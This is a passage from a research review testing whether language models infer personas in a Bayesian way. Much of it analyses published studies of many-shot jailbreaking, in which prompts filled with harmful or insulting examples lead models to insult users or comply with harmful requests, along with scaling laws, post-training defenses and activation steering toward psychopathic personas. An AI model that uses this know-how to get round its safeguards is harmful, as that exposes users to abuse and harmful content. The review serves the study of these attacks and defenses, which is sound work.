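Order had a small effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. After 256 random zeros and ones, using a single order added 0.020 bits of loss per prediction, and averaging over orders reduced this to about 0.002. On a standard multiple-choice exam with eight worked examples in the prompt, the probability of the right answer varied with the order of the examples, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order tried. Order mattered more when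 the prompt contained passages of evidence for a factual question. Averaging over orders reduced loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a small order effect on random zeros and ones does not guarantee a small effect on other tasks.

Chlon and colleagues traced the order effect to how transformers represent position. When they renumbered the positions in Qwen2.5-7B so that each example started from the same number, the variation between orders fell about 21-fold and the predictions became only slightly worse. Small transformers that they trained without position information had no order effect. Order sensitivity is therefore a side effect of the position information that language models need to read ordinary sentences.

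Chlon and colleagues accept that order effects refute the exact version of the Bayesian claim, on which every prompt yields a consistent posterior. A weaker version, that the average over orders is close to a Bayesian prediction, holds in their tasks. But the researcher does that averaging, while a user sends a prompt in one order and receives one answer. If two personas are about equally likely, the order of the examples could decide which one the model adopts, whereas if one persona has a 99% probability, order will hardly matter. An experimenter who shuffles the examples and averages the results could therefore find the predicted crossover point even though many individual prompts cross earlier or later.

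The weaker version may still be useful. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can help people understand a system that only roughly approximates it, partly because the system's deviations from the model are informative. Used this way, the Bayesian model is closer to Dennett's intentional stance than to a claim about mechanism.

### When the hidden variable is a person's taste

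In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could infer a simulated traveler's fixed preferences for departure time, flight duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveler chose. After each round, the researchers measured how often the model picked the traveler's favorite from new sets of three flights, and compared the result with an exact Bayesian calculation over all 624 possible travelers.

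| | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the travelers' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian recommendations | 57% | 76% |

Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. Without special training, most of the models barely improved after the first round, so they failed to accumulate evidence. Asking them to reason step by step, extending the task to 30 rounds and using base models didn't help much. When the travelers were real people, the models without special training did well from the start but again did not improve. Qiu and colleagues argue that a good prior was enough here because people's tastes are predictable (most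 prefer cheap flights).

Further training improved the models' updating. Training them to imitate the Bayesian calculation worked better than training them to imitate the true choices, even though the Bayesian recommendations were often wrong in early rounds. The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and products. Transformers can therefore learn to update in roughly the right way, but ordinary training had not taught these models to do so in this task.

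*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) retested three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the exact calculation 84% of the time, the one trained on true choices 69%, and the original about as often as chance. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change the accuracy of the two trained versions, so both passed the test for order effects. This test is lenient, because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual recommendations change.

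The researchers also examined the models' internal activations. A simple classifier could identify the traveler's likely tastes from activations in the middle layers of both trained versions, but not of the original. The researchers then inserted activations typical of a particular taste to test whether the recommendation would change when the new belief about the traveler implied that it should, and otherwise stay the same. The Bayesian-trained version responded correctly 77% of the time. The version trained on true choices did so 52% of the time, close to chance, so it represented the traveler's tastes but made little use of them.

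In another experiment, they restricted which parts of the prompt the Bayesian-trained model could draw on. Agreement with the exact calculation fell from 84% to 56% when the model could only pass a running belief from round to round, and to 68% when it could only gather all the evidence at the end. Neither route is sufficient alone, but the second seems closer to what the model does. A model may therefore work out most of its belief when it answers, even though it behaves as if it had updated after every example.

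The untrained models' failure is evidence against a general ability to infer things about people, but only indirect evidence about personas. To recommend a flight, a model has to estimate someone else's tastes and then score three flights against them. In persona inference, the model infers traits of the speaker whose text it is continuing, which is much closer to the pre-training task. A fairer test would be to have a base model continue the traveler's own list of choices.

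### Which hidden variable?

When a model passes such a test, researchers can sometimes identify what it has inferred. Chlon and colleagues could read the number of ones so far almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. When they copied the relevant part of those activations into a prompt with a different count, the prediction moved 85–88% of the way to the one the copied count implied. The hidden variable the model uses in this task is a tally. Once we know the tally, describing the model as playing a gambler who has watched the coin doesn't help us predict its output.

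The flight task comes closer, because the model infers several facts about one person. But Qiu and colleagues made every combination of tastes equally likely, so knowing that a traveler likes cheap flights reveals essentially nothing about their preferred departure time. The travelers lack the correlated traits that make up a persona, and even a perfect score would show only that a model can estimate four separate quantities. To test for something like a persona, the researchers would have to draw travelers from a few types, such as business travelers who pay more to leave early and avoid stops. They could then check whether a model that has seen only choices about price also predicts the departure time.

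## Does many-shot jailbreaking scale as persona inference says it should?

Declining to insult users is one of the Assistant's traits, and researchers have measured how many examples of the opposite behavior it takes to undo it. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains examples of an assistant doing what post-training taught the model not to do, and with enough of them the model does it too. Persona inference easily explains this, since each example is evidence that this assistant is not the usual one and gradually moves the posterior to a persona that behaves differently. The explanation also has implications for how the probability of the behavior should change with the number of examples, and experiments with hundreds of examples can test these far better than five rounds of flight choices.

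### The measured power law

The main measurements come from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), which tested five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On yes/no questions about psychopathic traits, all five gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time after about 128 shots. Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half of its replies after about 8 shots and in more than 90% after 256. It complied with at most about 1% of requests for harmful content after 8 shots and with 39–73% after 205, depending on the category.

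Percentages reveal little while a behavior is still very rare. Anil and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability that a model assigned to an undesirable response, and took its negative logarithm. With natural logarithms, this is 6.9 for a probability of 0.1%, 0.69 for 50% and zero for certainty. The average over many questions followed a power law in the number of shots n:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{response} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C n^{-\beta} + F$$

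C sets the height of the curve, β sets how fast it falls, and F is the floor it approaches. If F is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and C sets its intercept and β sets its slope. Each doubling of the shots then divides the negative log-probability by the same factor. At β = 0.5, for example, quadrupling the shots halves it.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger values of β and needed fewer shots. In persona terms, they got more evidence from each example. That is plausible, but persona inference didn't predict it, and larger models might also be better at copying or at finding a task rule. The finding also depends partly on the formula. For two ordinary benchmarks, on truthfulness and school mathematics, Anil and colleagues fit the results from an older family of models well using the same exponent for every size, so that size changed only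 the floor. That formula did not work for the psychopathy questions.

Power laws also appeared on six datasets unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as other in-context learning. The result also means that the power law is not a sign of personas in particular.

### Why two personas do not produce a power law

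In the forum example, the prior probability of the rude poster is 1 in 1,000, each curt post triples the odds that the poster is the rude one, and only the rude poster answers a provocation with an insult. The negative log-probability of an insult falls from 3.6 after three posts to 0.86 after six, a factor of about 4. Going from 5 posts to 10 divides it by 97, and going from 10 to 20 divides it by about 59,000. Under a power law, each doubling would divide it by the same factor. The factor grows here because the probability of the polite persona shrinks exponentially once the rude persona is more probable.

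The insult rates show the same problem without any curve fitting. If every shot adds the same amount to the log-odds, the S-shaped curve is symmetrical around the point where it crosses 50%. Claude 2.0 started below 10% and reached 50% at 8 shots, so it should have passed 90% by 16 shots, but it needed about 256. Some of the delay could come from averaging over questions that cross 50% at different numbers of shots. Still, the simplest version of persona inference, with two fixed personas and equally informative shots, does not fit these data.

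The usual fix is to discount later shots, as Bigelow and colleagues do, so that the n-th shot adds evidence roughly in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. At α = 0.5, the curve in the forum example still bends, but less. Doubling from 40 posts to 80 divides the negative log-probability by 13, and doubling again to 160 divides it by 57.

Only at α = 1 does the line become straight. The total evidence then grows with the logarithm of N, and well past the crossover

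$$-\log P(B \mid N \text{ shots}) \approx \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\, N^{-g}$$

where g is the strength of the evidence. This has the form of the measured law, with the prior odds against B as the intercept C and the strength of the evidence as the slope β. A model whose personas differ in how quickly the evidence separates them could also produce a nearly straight line over a limited range, because a sum of exponentials with different rates can resemble a power law.

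These repairs are possible, but other mechanisms produce a power law without them. For the program that starts with a tally of 1 curt post and 999 ordinary ones, the negative log-probability of another curt post after n curt posts is close to 999/n once n is large, a power law with an exponent of 1. Starting with more ordinary posts in the tally raises the intercept but does not change the slope.

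Anil and colleagues derive a similar law from the way transformers work. They assume that one attention head, which gathers information from earlier tokens, averages over all the shots in the prompt, and that the rest of the model uses only this average. As the number of shots, n, grows, random differences between them cancel out, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n. Nothing in this derivation represents a speaker or even a hypothesis. But in its basic form it gives an exponent of 1, so it doesn't by itself explain why the exponent varies with model size.

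### What post-training did to the curve

If post-training only lowers the prior on bad personas, the formula for α = 1 implies a higher intercept and an unchanged slope. Anil and colleagues found this pattern in both stages of ordinary post-training. Supervised learning, which trains a model on good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalizes bad ones, each raised the intercept without lowering the exponent. The same happened when the training data included many-shot attacks of up to ten shots with harmless replies, and the floor F didn't shift noticeably.

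A higher intercept can still provide considerable protection. With F at zero, it takes $(C/L)^{1/\beta}$ shots to bring the negative log-probability down to a level L. Doubling C quadruples this number if β is 0.5 and multiplies it by 16 if β is 0.25. But a long enough prompt always reaches L. Anil and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that, if a model does Bayesian inference over its prompt, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behavior the model is capable of.

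After enough supervised training on harmless replies, adding more examples of harmless replies to the prompt no longer made such replies more likely. Persona inference predicts this, because a model that is already nearly certain it is continuing a harmless persona has little to learn from more examples. But a model that had simply learned to give harmless replies regardless of the examples would produce the same result.

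The intercept is hard to read as a prior because the training experiments measured the probability of whole written responses. For insults, the negative log-probability was roughly 100 to 160. Most of that reflects the exact wording of the insult, since even a 50% chance of insulting the user at all contributes only 0.69. Training that changed the model's style could therefore raise the intercept without changing the model's prior on insulting personas, and more shots could lower the curve by teaching the model the style of the examples.

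Anil and colleagues ruled out one simple version of this concern. Reinforcement learning can make a model's predictions more or less concentrated overall, but adjusting for that removed only a small part of the rise. But the negative log-probability of harmless responses also rose during reinforcement learning, which they attribute to a mismatch between the trained model's responses and the test set's. The same mismatch could affect the harmful responses. Yes/no questions would largely avoid the problem, because the answer is a single word.

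### A scaling law derived from Bayes' rule

Anil and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted the data, whereas Arora and colleagues derived one from Bayes' rule. The derived formula is the mixture equation with tasks in place of personas, and ρ is the prior probability of a task.

For one task that fits the examples (+) and one that doesn't (−), the probability of the next example after n shots is

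$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn}}$$

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of such an example under each task. The efficiency K lets an example count for more or less than one full Bayesian update, since examples differ in length and informativeness. The formula treats all examples as identical, so it describes only average behavior.

The log-odds between the tasks are log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn log(P₊/P₋), which is the equation for the two posters with n multiplied by K. If ρ₊ is 1 in 1,000, P₊ is 0.9 and P₋ is 0.3, the two tasks become equally likely at 6.3 shots for K = 1 and at 63 shots for K = 0.1. With more shots, the probability levels off at P₊. K only rescales the number of shots, so under this law every shot still adds the same amount of evidence.

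Arora and colleagues compared it with Anil and colleagues' power law and with two laws that level off at both ends: a bounded power law, which Anil and colleagues had also tried because it fitted better at small numbers of shots, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The rival formulas give the negative log-probability, but Arora and colleagues calculated all errors on the probabilities, as a share of the average probability. In the table, the errors for the toy models are averages over five model sizes, and the letters in the rival formulas are constants to fit.

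| Law | Formula | Toy models, predicted from the first 5% of points | Toy models, predicted from the first 10% | Seven real models, fit to the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | p(n), as above | 4.9% | 4.4% | 16.3% |
| Power | $Cn^{-\beta} + F$ | 6.2% | 4.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power | $C(1 + n/n_c)^{-\beta} + F$ | 11.4% | 5.7% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | $C/(1 + (n/n_c)^{\beta}) + F$ | 8.1% | 6.1% | 16.0% |

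The researchers trained the toy models on GINC, the artificial text with five known generators. The fitted parameters made sense for these models. The priors for the five generators were roughly equal, which matches the training mix, and efficiency was higher for longer examples. The Bayesian law succeeded most clearly when predicting from the first 5% of the points, where it had the lowest error for every model size. It also had the lowest error by a wide margin when the researchers repeated the test on models trained with a different schedule.

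However, the power law was slightly better on average when predicting from the first 10%, 20% or 50% of the points. The Bayesian law in the table is also a simplified version, in which Arora and colleagues forced many of the per-example probabilities to be equal to reduce the number of parameters. Without that restriction, its error when predicting from the first 5% was 18.2%, worse than any of the rivals. The Bayesian law's success therefore depends on the restriction as well as on Bayes' rule.

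The seven real models were post-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their six tests were two reasoning benchmarks (one on logic and one on commonsense), three tests of dark personality traits and one test with harmful requests. Most differences between the laws were not statistically significant.

The errors also differed greatly between tests, which the overall averages don't show. All four laws had average errors of about 5% on the personality questions, but 62–66% on the harmful requests, which are the actual many-shot jailbreaking data. None of the laws describes those curves well enough to favor an explanation. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian reading, but because other laws fit equally well, they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

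They do argue against the attention-averaging derivation, on the grounds that it predicts a pure power law while laws that level off at both ends fit real models better. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Anil and colleagues also consider a head that gives some attention to the token at the start of the prompt. That token's influence falls as $1/(1 + n/n_c)$, which already levels off at small n and has the form of the bounded power law with an exponent of 1.

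### Does post-training change only the prior?

Because the law has separate terms for the prior and the per-example probabilities, refitting it after further training can show which of them changed. Arora and colleagues did this with their toy models, using supervised training on text from one of the five generators. A little training shifted the prior strongly toward that generator and left the models' knowledge of the others mostly intact. More training also lowered the probabilities the models assigned to the other generators' text, even after many examples of it in context. Larger models needed more training before their prior shifted.

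Preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, changed more than the prior. In the toy models, it lowered the per-example probabilities for all five generators, including the favored one. Arora and colleagues think this happened because the method rewards only the difference in likelihood between the two texts, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The curves also changed shape, and all four laws fitted them worse as training went on. The Bayesian law's average error rose from 2.8% before post-training to 7.0% after supervised training and 8.5% after preference optimization.

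Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained (Instruct) versions of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. Instruct had a lower prior on harmful replies and on the three dark personality traits, but its posterior still approached 1 with enough shots. They take this as further evidence that post-training changes only the prior over tasks, not the model's knowledge of them.

The paper's own fitted values do not support the word "merely". On the personality questions, the per-example probabilities were 0.53–0.63 for the base model and 0.98–1.00 for Instruct. Even when it assigned a persona probability 1, the base model gave the matching yes/no answer only slightly more often than chance, while Instruct gave it almost every time. On harmful requests the probability fell from 0.85 to 0.39, which lowers the ceiling of the curve as well as its starting point. K also fell by more than half on each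 personality test and more than doubled on harmful requests. K is hard to interpret alone, because the evidence per shot also depends on P₊ and P₋, but the change in the ceilings is enough to contradict a shift in the prior alone.

Stronger evidence comes from a defense that changes the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained many-shot attacks followed by an appropriate reply. Before this training, the negative log-probability of an insult fell steadily with more shots, but afterwards it stayed flat. On two sets of harmful requests not used in training, the slope became zero or slightly positive, and on a third it was shallower than before but still negative. After 48 shots of insults, two language models acting as judges rated 3–4% of the original model's replies appropriate,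 compared with 97–100% of the retrained model's.

The retrained model did as well as the original on a task where it had to work out from examples how to label ones and zeros. The training had removed the effect of the harmful examples without removing in-context learning in general. Ackerman and Panickssery note that this runs counter to Anil and colleagues' result, and they think this is because their own training data covered a wider range of formats.

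A flat curve is compatible with persona inference if the training taught the model that the assistant in the examples is not the one about to answer. The examples would then be poor evidence about the answer, just as Dana's curt posts are poor evidence about what Lee will write. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to strengthen this distinction by adding activations that separate the model's own text from the user's. Every version they tried either had too little effect or also disrupted normal use of the prompt. Their result would also fit a model that had learned a rule for recognizing such attacks that doesn't depend on who is speaking.

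A very low prior could also make the curve look flat for a while. Suppose the polite poster writes an insult once in a million posts. Until the probability of the rude persona reaches about one in a million, the polite poster accounts for nearly all of the small chance of an insult, so more evidence has no visible effect. If each shot triples the odds, staying flat for 48 shots would require a prior of about 1 in 10²⁹, which is hard to believe. If evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots, a prior of about 1 in 2 billion would be enough. Ackerman and Panickssery could test only as many shots as fit into 8,192 tokens, and they accept that the curve might start to fall beyond that. They consider this unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope over hundreds of shots in larger models.

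### Length, computation and contrary examples

Bigelow and colleagues reproduced Anil and colleagues' curves on Llama 3.1 8B, with a plateau within 128 shots. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that failures in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 depended more on the length of the context than on the number or harmfulness of the examples, and did not rise steadily. This would be expected if safety training becomes less effective in long contexts, and it counts against treating every shot as evidence about a persona.

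Prompt length doesn't explain the results on personality questions well, though. In Bigelow and colleagues' tests, the answer that matches the persona is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a long context alone should not make a model choose the matching answer nearly every time. Many-shot jailbreaking may therefore combine two effects, with the content of the examples mattering most for personality questions and prompt length mattering more for refusals.

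*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but that the success rate of an attack of any fixed length tended toward zero as the model used more computation to answer. In some cases it rose before it fell. A law that depends only on the prior and the number of shots has no term for computation. Defenders of persona inference could say that the model's reasoning is more text by the Assistant, and so more evidence for the usual persona, but the reasoning could equally well be a check of the request against a rule.

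If persona inference is right, examples of good behavior should make the jailbreak less successful. When Anil and colleagues added 20 refusals to prompts with 205 harmful shots, the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. That small drop fits persona inference if refusals and harmful shots carry similar amounts of evidence, since 20 refusals should then offset only a small part of the 205 harmful shots. A written warning that the prompt might be a trick lowered the rate to 2%. This is also consistent with persona inference, because a trick would explain why the examples are there without implying anything about the Assistant's character, but it is equally consistent with ordinary instruction following.

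*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defense that uses one fixed safety example and no training. It explains many-shot jailbreaking as a drift in the model's internal representations, similar to the effect of fine-tuning on the examples. If one safety example can offset a long series of harmful ones, it is implausible that the model weights all examples equally. The safety example would have to be far more informative than the others or, if it comes last, get the extra weight that models gave to recent coin flips.

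## Can the turning point be predicted when a model is steered?

Several laws fit many-shot curves about equally well when only the number of shots varies. Bigelow and colleagues set a harder test by also using activation steering to make a persona more or less likely from the start. They then tried to predict how many shots the model would need before it answered as that persona.

### How steering works

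As a transformer reads a text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. To find a direction for psychopathy, Bigelow and colleagues give the model a yes/no question about a psychopathic statement, together with the answer a psychopath would give, and record the activations at the last token in one layer. They do the same with answers a psychopath would not give. The direction d is the difference between the two averages:

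$$d = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

Here h(x) stands for the activations after prompt x, and D₊ and D₋ are the sets of prompts with matching and non-matching answers. For example, if each token had only two activations, averages of (3, 1) for D₊ and (1, 2) for D₋ would give d = (2, −1). Steering adds d, multiplied by a strength m, to that layer's activations while the model runs. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

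Bigelow and colleagues also assume the linear representation hypothesis, under which activations are weighted sums of nearly independent directions, one for each concept. A simple classifier can then calculate the log-odds of a persona by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. The weights point along d. In the example, the weights and d are both (2, −1), so adding d once raises the log-odds by 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5, regardless of the starting activations.

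In Bayes' rule, the prior is the part of the log-odds that doesn't depend on the evidence. Steering adds an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change of prior. They treat shots as evidence because the effect of shots grows with their number. But a single extra piece of evidence of fixed strength would also add a constant, so calling steering a change of prior is a weak claim.

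### The equation and its crossover

Steering adds one term to the log-odds formula that Bigelow and colleagues use for shots:

$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here m is the steering strength and a is the amount that one unit of steering adds. As before, b is the prior log-odds, N the number of shots, γ the strength of the evidence and α the discount on later shots.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point for any steering strength:

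$$N^*(m) = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose b = −4 in natural logarithms (a prior probability of 1.8%), a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The unsteered model crosses over at 16 shots. The crossover moves to 4 shots with m = 1, 36 with m = −1, and 0 with m = 2. The square roots of these numbers are 4, 2, 6 and 0, so each unit of steering shifts the curve by 2 when it is plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$.

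A small change in steering can change the model's answers suddenly when the prompt length is near the crossover, but makes almost no difference far from it. At 4 shots, one unit of steering raises the probability of the persona from 12% to 50%. At 64 shots, it raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%.

### The experiment

Bigelow and colleagues used five questionnaires of 1,000 yes/no statements each, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 questions answered as the persona would answer them, followed by a new question. For each of 25 prompt lengths, they sampled 100 prompts and averaged the probability that the model gave the persona's answer.

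They repeated this at 33 steering strengths from −10 to +10. They steered only the layer where steering had worked best in a preliminary test, which was layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in their main results. Then they fitted the equation's four constants separately for each persona and model, using 725 averages from 29 of the strengths.

To test the equation, they left out the results for two or three neighboring steering strengths, fitted the constants to the rest and predicted the results they had left out. The table gives the correlations between the predicted and actual results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

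| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |

The 70B model started answering as the persona after only a few shots, while the smaller models often needed more. All four models are from 2024, so the results cover a range of sizes but not newer post-training.

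An independent evaluation, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), varied shots and steering strength separately. For broad targets, a few shots produced most of the effect, and then the effect leveled off, as the equation predicts. For narrowly specified targets, extra shots helped less and sometimes hurt. The equation cannot produce that decline, because in it every additional matching shot raises the log-odds.

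### How demanding the test is

A single many-shot curve is easy to fit, because b, γ and α can all be adjusted to match it. With steering, the same four constants must fit 29 curves, and the curves must shift sideways without changing shape, as they should if only the prior changes.

Because the questionnaires balance "yes" and "no" answers, a direction that only made "yes" more likely would not raise the average. To work as it did, steering had to affect something the model later combined with the content of the statement. That could be a persona or a rule such as "give the answer a bad person would give".

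The predictions are less impressive than the correlations suggest. Near zero, the tested strengths are only 0.1 apart, so the researchers might predict the curves at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from those at 0 and 0.4. Any smooth interpolation would probably do well. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since crossover predictions that were all double the measured values would still correlate perfectly with them. And because each persona has its own constants, the equation can't predict the crossover for a persona that nobody has measured. A harder test would be to fit the constants using only unsteered prompts and prompts without shots, then predict the results for every combination of steering and shots.

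The equation is also looser than Bayes' rule. It sets the probability of the persona's answer equal to the probability of the persona, which implies that the default persona never gives that answer. But then a single shot would rule out the default. Even if the default occasionally gave that answer, a few shots would overcome a very low prior, as in the earlier example with insults.

Bigelow and colleagues avoid this result by fitting γ and α to the data instead of calculating the strength of the evidence from how the two personas answer. The Llama 70B model, which needed only a few shots, may be closer to that calculation than the smaller models are. The good fit is evidence that the effects of shots and steering add on the log-odds scale, but not that the model gives each shot the weight a consistent Bayesian would.

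### Where the pattern weakens

The equation fits averages over many prompts better than it fits the raw data. Bigelow and colleagues compare this to research on people, whose individual judgments may be poor while their average is close to optimal. Chlon and colleagues similarly found that order effects largely cancel when averaged over orders. But averaging can also create a smooth curve that no single prompt follows. If every prompt switched abruptly from the default to the persona, but at a different number of shots, the average would still rise gradually. The fitted γ and α may therefore partly describe differences between prompts rather than how a model accumulates evidence within one.

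The correlation falls to 0.87 for traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science or music. An ordinary assistant often claims to be interested in science, so for these traits the probability of a matching answer is a poor measure of the probability of a distinct persona.

The equation also fits the task with permuted sentiment labels, which involves no persona. Steering there pushes the model from the standard labels toward the permuted ones, so any prior it changes is a prior on a labeling rule. Bigelow and colleagues accept this, since their theory is about concepts in general, not just personas. The steering results therefore share the S-shaped curve's weakness as evidence for persona inference in particular.

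In some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that their method of computing the direction may have failed, or that these models may represent beliefs non-linearly or may not represent the concept clearly enough. All three are possible, but a failure to steer can't count against the theory unless researchers can establish independently which one applies.

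Strong steering breaks the pattern even in the models where weak steering follows it. The equation implies that the probability of the persona's answer should approach 100% as m increases and 0% as m decreases. In Llama 3.1 8B, this held up to strengths of about 3 for the three dark traits and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. With much stronger steering, the probability moved toward 50%, even after very long prompts. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that beliefs are linear only within part of the activation space.

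Related experiments support that conclusion. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 infer a bell curve from samples and found that the model's beliefs lay along curved surfaces in its activations. Steering in a straight line moved the activations off the surface and had unintended effects. The directions for related concepts also aren't independent. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward sadness, and the model also rated stories as angrier.

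Another possible, simpler explanation for the convergence on 50% is that strong steering makes the model answer "yes" to everything, which would match the persona on exactly half of the statements. The average would then look like guessing even though steering determined every answer. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this problem after finding that strong steering can simply push a model toward one answer option, an effect that disappears when researchers balance the labels. Separate averages for statements where the persona would answer "yes" and those where it would answer "no" would show whether that happened here.

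### Do examples and steering move the same direction?

The additive pattern would make sense if shots and steering changed the same internal quantity, but two separate mechanisms would produce the same curves if their effects added up just before the answer. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing how prompts and steering change the activations.

In an exploratory experiment, Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the psychopathy direction with worked examples already in the prompt. Its similarity to the original direction dropped sharply after the first example. When scaled to the same length as the original, the new directions also had a weaker effect on behavior. This counts against the persona having one fixed direction, because the examples should then have left it unchanged. However, the original direction still works on prompts that contain examples, so treating it as fixed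 may be a usable approximation.

According to *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes a trait's direction from the difference between activations under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that suppress it. It then steers the model by adding that direction with the same strength at each position. If a direction taken from prompts can steer a model without those prompts, prompting and steering must overlap to some extent. This doesn't establish that each additional shot moves the activations further along the same direction, as the equation's interpretation requires.

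Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two methods token by token. They measured how much a steering prompt changed a model's activations at each token of the responses the model had written under that prompt. For flattery in Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt strongly changed some tokens and barely affected others, whereas ordinary steering pushes them all equally. Steering that learned to vary its strength in this way worked better than existing steering methods. The difference matters less for Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaires, where the answer is a single word, but it casts doubt on whether their result extends to longer replies.

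The closest independent test of steering as a prior uses coin flips. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from the difference between records with 75% and 25% heads, then added it to a model's activations and showed the model new flips. When they kept the direction in place throughout, as Bigelow and colleagues do, it added a constant to the log-odds in Llama 3.1 8B, as the equation requires. In Qwen3.8-27B, the added amount grew as more flips arrived. In Qwen3-8B, steering had no effect until new flips appeared, although the equation predicts an effect from the start, and the model's response to those flips fell from 0.67 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 means following them fully.

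Li and colleagues also tried adding the direction only once, at the last few tokens of the existing record. This is closer to giving the model an initial belief and letting it update. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the prediction about as much as a real difference between records would. After 16 new flips, at most 12% of the effect remained, compared with 42% for a belief based on real flips. An unrelated passage of the same length did not remove the effect, so the new flips caused the loss. Qwen3-8B gave similar results, while in Qwen3.8-27B the added belief lasted at least as long as one based on real flips.

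In the two smaller models, then, steering resembles a lasting change of prior only while it is on. Bigelow and colleagues' equation can still predict behavior in their setup, because they steer the model both while it reads the shots and when it answers. But if steering had really raised a model's prior for a persona, that persona should remain more likely after the steering stops, until evidence outweighs it.

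## Do examples of one trait shift traits that were not shown?

In the many-shot and steering experiments, researchers measured the same trait that the examples displayed, so the results couldn't show whether the model had inferred a persona or followed a rule. A change in a trait that the examples didn't show is more specific evidence of a persona, because copying or a narrow rule wouldn't explain why curt posts would change the answer about the lost wallet.

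The evidence is stronger when the measured trait is further from the shown one. A slightly broader rule can explain a behavior that only spreads to a new subject. But if facts about someone's life change the opinions a model expresses, a simple rule that covers both is much harder to find.

### The same behavior on a new subject

An experiment with wrong sums shows why it matters how different the test question is from the examples. In 2023, GPT-4 made more mistakes in completing a sum after a prompt full of wrong sums, although the error rate didn't rise steadily with the number of examples and stayed below 40% even after 1,024 of them. The model could have been imitating a careless or joking writer, or just copying the errors in the prompt. Ending the test with a geography question would have measured whether the errors transferred to another subject. If each wrong sum were independent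 evidence of a careless or joking writer, 1,024 of them should have had a much larger effect.

Anil and colleagues came closer to testing transfer with their many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0. They filled the prompt with harmful answers, then made a request from a category that none of the examples covered. The attack failed when all the examples came from a single other category, but it worked about as well as an ordinary many-shot attack when they came from every category except the target. Most of the categories they tested showed this pattern.

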